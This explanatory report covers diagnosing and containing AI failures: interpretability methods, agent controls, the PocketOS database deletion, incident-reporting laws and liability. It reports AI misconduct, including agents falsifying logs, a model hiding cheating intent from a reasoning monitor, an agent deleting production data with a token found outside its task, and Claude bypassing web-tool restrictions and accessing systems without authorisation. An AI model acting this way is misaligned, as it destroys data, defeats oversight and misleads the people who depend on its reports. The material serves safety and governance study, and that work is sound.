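The reasoning text is more informative about long plans than about short answers. A hint can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without the model needing to write anything down, but an agent that has to coordinate dozens of steps probably needs to write some of them down. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that another model reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They wrote about this openly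 and seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text.

Training could easily remove that openness. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model in training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. A developer that trains a model not to produce embarrassing reasoning may therefore be destroying evidence it will later need.

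### Why an apology is not a diagnosis

People often ask an agent to explain itself after something goes wrong, and the reply can be strikingly contrite. For example, a coding agent wrote a confession after deleting the database of the software company PocketOS. But the model is only continuing a conversation that now contains a disaster and an angry question, and an apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation. A different model would probably apologise too if someone pasted in the log and blamed it for the damage.

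In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with the model's own explanation of how it does so. Inside the network, one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned this textbook explanation separately from the method it used.

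Models may have some limited access to their own internal states. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of its research on model internals, lists evidence for this from October 2025. The researchers inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, named the right concept only about 20 per cent of the time, so an investigator cannot rely on a model's account of its internal states.

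A model's explanation of its error can still suggest what to test. If the airline assistant's explanation is that it confused the bereavement fare with the staff fare, an engineer can remove the staff fare from the documents and rerun the conversation. If the error remains, the explanation was wrong.

### Features and the paths between them

Looking inside the network avoids relying on the model's account, but the numbers there are hard to read because concepts overlap, the problem researchers call superposition. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's numbers into a much longer list, with one entry for each feature, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list. Training minimises:

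*loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of all the feature strengths)*

The number λ sets how heavily the training penalises active features, which leaves most of them at zero for any given text. In the earlier triangle of refund, baggage and bereavement, equal amounts of all three cancel out, so refund at 1 and bereavement at 1 give the same numbers as refund at 3, baggage at 2 and bereavement at 3. The penalty leads the autoencoder to use the first description, because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 8.

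Researchers label each feature in the resulting dictionary by reading the texts in which it is most active, so each label is a guess that they still have to test.

To follow a calculation from prompt to answer, Anthropic's researchers build an attribution graph. They replace parts of the network with a substitute made of features, and calculate how each active feature affects those in later layers:

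*contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one*

Removing the weak contributions leaves a graph small enough for a person to study. The substitute does not match the original model exactly, so the graph also marks the part of each calculation that the substitute misses. To test the graph, the researchers strengthen or weaken features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

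Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts. They found features for declining to answer that are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, so the model answers. This works for Michael Jordan, whose sport the model can name correctly. "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up, doesn't activate the suppressing features, so the model declines.

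The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not reliably identify his papers. The researchers also produced the error deliberately. When they changed the relevant features while asking about Michael Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he played chess.

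A deployer can use an explanation like this to decide what else to test. The airline might find that its assistant invents rules mostly for fares that have common industry names but conditions specific to the airline. It could check this by asking the assistant ordinary questions, without access to the model's internal workings.

The researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work, and the airline's assistant receives thousands of words of instructions and policies with every question.

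### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer that has an earlier version of a model without the fault can look for what changed. OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, it also started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

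The researchers ran the original and retrained models on the same prompts, used a feature dictionary to measure each feature's activity in both, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then changed the strength of the top-ranked features. The feature with the greatest effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. In one case, further training on only 120 good examples restored normal behaviour.

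When the researchers changed the feature, the behaviour changed too, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The feature could also give an early warning, because in some cases it became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was wrong, before the usual test found any bad behaviour. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins, by contrast, relied on counting words and auditing rewards.

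But the researchers had caused the fault themselves, so they knew which training data was responsible. In a real investigation, thousands of features may change between two versions for harmless reasons. Only someone with both sets of weights can make the comparison, so the airline cannot.

### Putting internal activity into words

Reading features one at a time is slow, so researchers have begun training models to describe internal activity directly. According to Anthropic, a December 2025 project called activation oracles trains language models to answer, in ordinary language, questions about their own activations. A researcher copies these internal numbers from one run into the oracle's input and asks, for example, whether the model was treating the conversation as a test.

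Asking an oracle takes seconds instead of hours, and the investigator does not have to know in advance which feature to look for. But the oracle's answer is also text generated by a model, and it may be a guess based on the subject of the conversation or a plausible invention. An answer such as "the model confused two policies" is another hypothesis that engineers still have to test by changing the model's internal activity or the prompt.

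### The dispute over what inspection can achieve

In April 2025 Amodei hoped that within five to ten years there would be something like an MRI scan for AI, a reliable inspection that would reveal a model's faults before release. He also set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. A few months earlier, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose contributors included Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff, had given a more cautious assessment. It described many problems that the field had to solve before it could deliver most of its practical benefits.

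AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken approach. A large network has too many weakly connected parts for anyone to reduce it to a simple mechanism, just as the weather has too many molecules for meteorologists to forecast it by following each one. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp fits into a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, developers could presumably build a much smaller one. Any short explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

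The article also points to the poor record of attempts to explain models by their internal workings. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly decided a model's answer, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, and its explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The company's sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and in March 2025 it made work on them a lower priority.

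The argument about size seems weaker when the aim is to diagnose one failure rather than understand a whole model. An engineer who wants to know why the assistant wrote "60" needs only the parts that affected that answer, and the account of invented answers fits into a paragraph. The point about rare cases is harder to dismiss, because an explanation that holds for most prompts may not hold for the one that caused the complaint. The article recommends working from broad patterns of activity, an approach its author helped to develop. OpenAI's persona study, published a month later, falls between the two approaches. It used a dictionary of features but found one broad tendency rather than a step-by-step mechanism.

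Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since turned to practical uses. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model sometimes recognised that it was taking a safety test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often. They could do this without fully understanding how it recognised tests. The DeepMind team now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks of this kind on current models.

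Anthropic later made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

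A monitor can be useful without explaining what causes an error. If it detects that the assistant is about to state a policy it has no basis for, the software can send the question to a clerk. The airline cannot build such a monitor for a model it rents, but it can ask the provider what its monitors detect, how many false alarms they raise and whether the provider will pass the alerts on.

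## Limiting the damage when the cause is unknown

A deployer can limit the damage from many failures without being able to explain them. For example, if an airline's payment software rejects any refund above $200 that a clerk has not approved, the airline's AI assistant cannot issue a $900 refund on its own. The rule works whether the error comes from an outdated policy document, a rounding fault on a chip or a behavior the model learned in training.

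A limit also makes it less important to know how often severe errors happen, which is the hardest figure to estimate. Suppose the assistant normally pays out about $15,000 a day, and the payment software stops it at $25,000. Then:

*maximum loss = $25,000 × days until somebody notices*

A fault that someone notices the same day costs at most $25,000, and one that lasts ten days costs at most $250,000, so the airline still needs monitoring to catch faults quickly. The daily limit covers only money that passes through the payment software, so it doesn't affect what the assistant tells customers.

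### Listing failures in advance

Engineers in fields such as aviation and car-making use a method called failure modes and effects analysis. Before release, a team lists the ways a system could fail, along with the causes, consequences and warning signs of each failure and the controls that could prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues adapt this method to AI and sort failures into four levels:

- Component: the model, its documents or the serving software produces something wrong, such as an incorrect deadline.
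- Operational loop: the agent's cycle of gathering information, acting and checking breaks down, as when it repeats a payment that has already gone through.
- Agentic conduct: the agent does something it has no authority to do, such as opening another passenger's record.
- Network and governance: the fault lies in how several agents or people work together, as when three refund agents each rely on another to check the policy.

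A serious incident can involve all four. For a customer-service agent that issues refunds, two rows of the analysis might look like this:

| Failure | Level | Likely causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund that the fare rules do not allow | Component | Outdated policy document; model misreads the fare type | Amount differs from the fare software's own calculation; clerks reverse more refunds | Payment software recalculates the amount; clerk approves anything above $200; daily limit |
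| Pays the same refund twice | Operational loop | Payment service times out after paying, and the agent tries again | Two payment calls for one booking; more time-outs | One refund per booking; stop after three failed calls; hold payments for a day |

Teams often rank failures by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. This can rank a trivial failure above a serious one. A clumsy reply might score 2 × 9 × 4 = 72, and a wrongly cancelled batch of bookings 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a team should review the most severe failures separately, whatever their total score.

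A list of possible failures will be incomplete, because it contains only those somebody imagined. It is easier to list every action the agent can take, such as paying, cancelling, deleting or sending a message. A cap on payments then limits the loss from wrong payments, even if nobody foresaw their cause.

### What each control stops and what it costs

An agent with narrow permissions can make mistakes only with what it can reach. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". The airline could let the assistant read only the booking of the passenger who has logged in, but the assistant could not then help that passenger with a companion's booking. Somebody also has to update the permissions whenever the job changes, which makes it tempting to grant broad ones at the start.

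An independent check is software outside the agent that compares each proposed action with what the task allows. The agent must not be able to switch it off. Fixed rules can block clear violations, and a separate monitor can look for steps that are ordinary alone but suspicious together, such as ten small refunds to one card. Depending on the risk, the software can record the action, pause it, ask a person, block it or isolate the whole system. When agents pass work to one another, Pan and colleagues recommend checking each important action against the original authorisation, because permissions can become less clear as agents summarise them. Every check adds a delay, and some will block valid refunds.

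Human confirmation helps when a decision needs judgement that the airline cannot write down as a rule. It is slow and, as the earlier example showed, can cost more than the errors it prevents, so the airline should keep it for large or irreversible actions. The design of the request also matters. Prisma, which makes database software, used to warn developers that a reset would delete all their data and then accept a single "y". It now refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person explicitly consents. The company argues that this is still not enough and that software should make catastrophic actions impossible to start. Prisma is promoting a new product, but its argument is sound for actions that an agent never needs to take.

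Spending limits are easy to set up and work even if every other check fails. But an unusual day can trigger them when there is no fault. If a storm cancels forty flights, valid refunds could reach the $25,000 limit by mid-morning, and someone has to be available to raise it.

Automatic cut-offs stop the agent when something unusual happens, such as a burst of deletions or repeated errors. They are necessary because agents can act too fast for people to intervene. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a case in September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. At that rate, a limit of 100 deletions would have stopped it in under a quarter of a second. However, cut-offs interrupt legitimate bulk work and can leave a job half done, for example with a booking cancelled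 but no refund paid.

Delaying permanent actions gives people time to notice a mistake and reverse it. A database can keep deleted data for two days before erasing it, and an airline can hold each refund for a day before sending the money. But customers then wait longer for their refunds, and personal data stays on the server after someone has asked to delete it.

Separate backups protect data only if the agent cannot reach them. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to Cross, Baude recovered them only because Claude had no access to Dropbox's history of earlier versions. Backups take up storage and miss whatever changed since the last copy, and someone has to practise restoring them. Tokar (2026) recounts in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just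 a Hypothesis* how the software company GitLab lost its production database in 2017, in an incident that did not involve AI, while an engineer was repairing a copy of it. Several backup systems turned out to be unusable, and the company recovered using a snapshot made six hours earlier for a test environment.

When the assistant makes errors, the airline can switch to a simpler system, such as a page of fare rules and a form that goes to a clerk. Customers get slower service, and the airline needs enough clerks to process the forms. Handling 100,000 cases a month at three minutes each would take about 31 full-time clerks. An airline that has replaced most of its clerks with the assistant no longer has this option.

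Rollback can remove a fault that a recent change introduced, even before anyone knows which part of the change caused it. If the release was staged, the fault does less damage before the rollback because fewer customers encounter it. However, rollback also removes the new version's improvements, and it can't recover money that the assistant has already sent. It doesn't help if the previous version has the same fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

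### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

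Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data.

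The agent then sent Railway a single deletion command. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the production database was gone in nine seconds. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.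 So most of the disruption seems to have come from the delay in reaching someone who could restore the data.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's article for Railway, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the command deleted the volume immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since added the same delay to the command. Railway says the backups only appeared to be unavailable, and that it also keeps disaster copies at another site.

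Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the production database. But Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token that can only manage domains, so part of Crane's complaint seems valid.

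Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had called an old part of the system. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reported no reply. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

| What happened | Who reports it | What would have stopped it or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
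| The agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting storage | Crane | An automatic stop after a credential error, with a request for help |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Crane; Railway confirms the token was on the machine | Access only to the files the task needed |
| The token worked on production data | Crane and Railway | A token limited to the staging environment |
| The command deleted the volume at once | Crane and Railway | Confirmation by a person, or a delayed deletion |
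| The backups disappeared | Crane says they were deleted; Railway says they looked unavailable | A backup with another provider, under a different login |
| Recovery took about two days | Crane and Leib | A practised restore, and a daily copy of bookings for each customer |

The agent wrote in its confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. None of these controls depends on whether this is true. Delayed deletion is the most convincing of them, because it would have given Crane two days to undo the command, and he alerted Railway within ten minutes. Crane says he was using the best model available and had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but these did not prevent the deletion. He concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice.

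PocketOS also had less protection than it appeared to have, because its separate staging environment and backups did not fail independently. One token was enough to reach the production data, delete it and make its backups unavailable to Crane.

### When an agent gets around a control

Railway had a delay on its website but not on the command the agent used. A blocked agent may find another route, so a control should protect the data or the money itself, whichever route a request takes.

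Anthropic encountered the same problem in its own testing. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

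In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect in the real world, but IANS reports that the company still restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing. In some of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so it might well have worked around a new rule too. A model with no connection cannot reach a real website, whatever causes the behaviour. However, this makes tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on a copy of a website.

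Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search had missed a batch of transcripts, and in August the company found the fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

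A tester could easily catch such an error by trying to reach an outside address before each run. But a correct configuration does not help when the model needs the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions.

### What organisations are seen to do

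Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to 9,705 entries in three databases of AI incidents in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They took one news article for each entry and had a language model extract and classify the responses reported in the article. The model found no response, or no AI incident, in 2,803 articles. The table covers 6,893 of the others. An entry can count in several rows, and each range shows the lowest and highest figures across the three databases.

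| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29–42% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13–16% |
| Training or support for staff and users | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Articles reported investigations considerably more often than restrictions, although a restriction can limit damage even when an investigation finds nothing. Companies may restrict their systems more often than the articles show, because journalists hear about lawsuits more readily than about a change to an agent's permissions, and most internal repairs never become public. Denial is probably also more common than the table shows, since articles rarely report that a company stayed silent. The researchers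 counted announced plans as responses and did not check whether any response worked.

The exact percentages depend on judgement. Two people labelled 300 of the entries and chose identical sets of labels for only 27 per cent, though they agreed much more often on individual labels. The large differences between rows are more reliable than the small ones.

### Routine approvals and believable answers

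People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. Pan and colleagues list it among the conditions that affect whether an organisation catches a technical fault. Suppose the airline's clerks have to approve all 5,000 refunds and cancellations a month, of which 40 are wrong. A clerk who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.2 per cent of the time. Requiring more approvals could make this worse, because clerks would have less time for each dangerous request.

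Some people skip approvals altogether. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article complained that programmers now set their agents to confirm everything automatically. One comment doesn't show how common this is, but the temptation is obvious when an agent asks for permission every few minutes.

The airline can measure how many bad refunds its clerks catch by adding a few deliberately wrong ones to the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If the clerks catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 36 and 81 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better than assuming that they catch everything. The approval screen should also show the booking and the fare rule, because a clerk who sees only the agent's summary cannot tell whether the agent read the wrong policy.

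Most of these controls apply to the system's actions and do little about a wrong answer that a customer believes. Air Canada's chatbot could cause a loss without permission to move money because Jake Moffatt bought the tickets himself. An assistant that can only talk could give a thousand customers the wrong deadline without failing a permission check or exceeding a spending limit.

Inserting deadlines and prices from the policy file reduces this risk for facts the file contains, but it helps less when a passenger's question involves two policies at once. The airline can also use its logs to find everyone who received a wrong answer and send them a correction. The correction may come too late to prevent a loss, since someone whose grandmother has just died may book a flight within minutes.

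## Reporting a failure, proving its cause and paying for it

An airline whose assistant gave out a wrong refund deadline may owe money to the passengers who relied on it, but it will rarely have to report the error to a regulator. The AI reporting laws passed so far mainly cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. Claimants can sometimes win compensation even when nobody has explained the model's error. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay without learning how its chatbot went wrong, and a new European law will help some claimants who cannot prove a cause.

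### Who has to report what

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That covers the leading developers but not companies that rent their models. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of these:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
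- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm (the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident)
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

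The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait to find the cause before reporting. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

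In the EU, the duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. *Article 73* (2024) requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Here too, a provider that cannot explain an error still has to report it.

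| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The same developers, if their models operate in New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
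| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |

Older guides to the EU rules, including 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), give August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed it. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives two new dates, an earlier one for uses such as hiring and credit and a later one for systems that are part of regulated products such as machinery. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* lists only the rules in Chapter III of the Act as postponed, and the reporting duty is in a different chapter, under Article 73. But the duty covers only systems that Chapter III classifies as high-risk, so in practice it starts when those rules do.

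The separate rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to the incidents described earlier. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Almost every error in the previous sections falls below these thresholds. A wrong refund deadline, the flattery in GPT-4o and the goblins would not count as critical safety incidents. The PocketOS deletion, which injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, would not count either. An airline's fare assistant is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, would probably qualify in California only as deception of the developer, because some agents had falsified their logs. Lawyers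 could dispute whether the falsification showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Other laws may still apply to everyday errors. If the assistant shows one passenger another's booking, the airline must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours under European data-protection law, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The California and New York laws will do little to warn deployers, because both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymous totals from 2027 and New York from 2028, but an airline will not be able to tell from these totals whether the model it rents was involved in an incident.

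A provider that has to report under Article 73 must also inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This could conflict with a quick rollback, so any company should save the model version, prompt, documents and logs before it changes anything.

European officials will be able to demand some of this material. The amendments reproduced in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* let the AI Office order companies it supervises to give access to their systems, explain them and retain data. The office can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to submit to an investigation. The threat of penalties should persuade companies to hand over their logs, but they cannot provide an explanation that nobody has.

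### Proving a claim when nobody knows the cause

Most claims for compensation require the injured person to prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, she has to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) extends strict liability to software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

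ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover his air fare, and neither PocketOS nor the professor who lost his lecture notes could have claimed for their data.

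EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but some claimants may have to rely on the old rules until their parliament acts. It is therefore worth checking when the national rules took effect before bringing a claim.

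Suppose that in 2027 Anna buys an AI agent that tidies home computers. The seller puts its own brand on the product but rents the model from a developer. Anna asks the agent to remove duplicate photographs, and it deletes the only copies of 20,000 family pictures. A recovery firm charges her €2,000 to get them back. The log records the deletion but not whether Anna approved it, and neither the seller nor the developer can reproduce the error.

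Under the directive, Anna first has to show that her claim is plausible, with evidence such as the log and the recovery firm's invoice. The court can then order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. She would ask for test results and records of similar complaints. If the seller refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The seller only has to disclose evidence it has, so keeping few records reduces what a company must hand over but also leaves it with less evidence to defend itself.

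The seller may disclose everything and the cause may still be unknown. In that case, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult for Anna, particularly because of technical complexity, and she has shown that they are likely. The directive's explanatory text gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. If the developer cannot explain its own model, Anna can therefore more easily show that proof would be excessively difficult.

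Anna can meet the second condition with statistics. Suppose tests show that the agent deletes originals without approval in 1 of every 2,000 clean-ups, while users mistakenly approve such a deletion in 1 of every 10,000. The agent is then five times as likely as Anna to have caused the loss, so the probability that it did is about 83 per cent. She does not need the feature dictionaries and attribution graphs that researchers use to study how a model works internally.

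The seller can still try to rebut the presumption. It could also argue that the product was not defective, because the directive's test is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. An agent that makes this mistake once in 2,000 clean-ups might make it less often than most people who do the job by hand. No court has yet decided what error rate the public has to accept under the new directive.

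The directive also contains a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This does not cover every error a developer cannot explain, because tests can reveal a defect without showing its mechanism, as ordinary tests would have done here. The defence is better suited to a fault that no existing test could have detected. Countries can choose to remove the defence.

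In an ordinary negligence claim, Anna would have to prove that the seller failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. She could not rely on the directive's presumptions, but she might not need to explain the model's behavior either. She could argue that the seller should have kept deleted files for 30 days, which would have prevented the loss whatever made the agent delete them.

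American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent:

*a precaution is worth taking if its cost < probability of harm × size of harm*

With a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a loss of €2,000, the expected harm is €1 per clean-up. If keeping the files costs five cents, not keeping them looks careless. But if the seller had kept them and a second, unforeseeable fault had erased those copies too, Anna's negligence claim would be much weaker, though her claim under the directive would hardly change.

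The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have given claimants similar help with proof in negligence cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagreed in October 2026 about bringing such rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison fits an agent that hurts someone, which the revised Product Liability Directive already covers. Cases of financial loss are harder, and claimants in those cases still depend on contracts and national negligence law.

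### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

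The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. The award, including interest and fees, was C$812.02. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, though the reasoning would apply to most companies with a chatbot on their website.

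Claims against developers have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the statement had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. By contrast, Air Canada gave its customers no comparable warning, and Moffatt believed what he read.

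*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed his mother's product-liability claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims against a supplier of hiring software to proceed on the theory that the supplier acted as an agent for the employers who used it. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated, but its ruling suggests that courts may hold suppliers liable as well as their customers.

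ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the attorney general's ten-count suit includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

### How contracts move the loss

Contracts are one reason the recorded costs of AI errors seldom fall on companies that supply models to others. Developers commonly make no promise in their business terms that outputs are accurate, exclude liability for indirect losses and limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many developers agree to defend business customers against copyright claims, but not against claims over wrong answers.

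Suppose the airline pays $10,000 a month for its model, and a fault in the model cancels bookings at a cost of $500,000. Even if the airline proved that the developer was responsible, it could recover at most $120,000 and would bear at least $380,000 itself. It would recover less if the contract treated lost ticket sales as an indirect loss.

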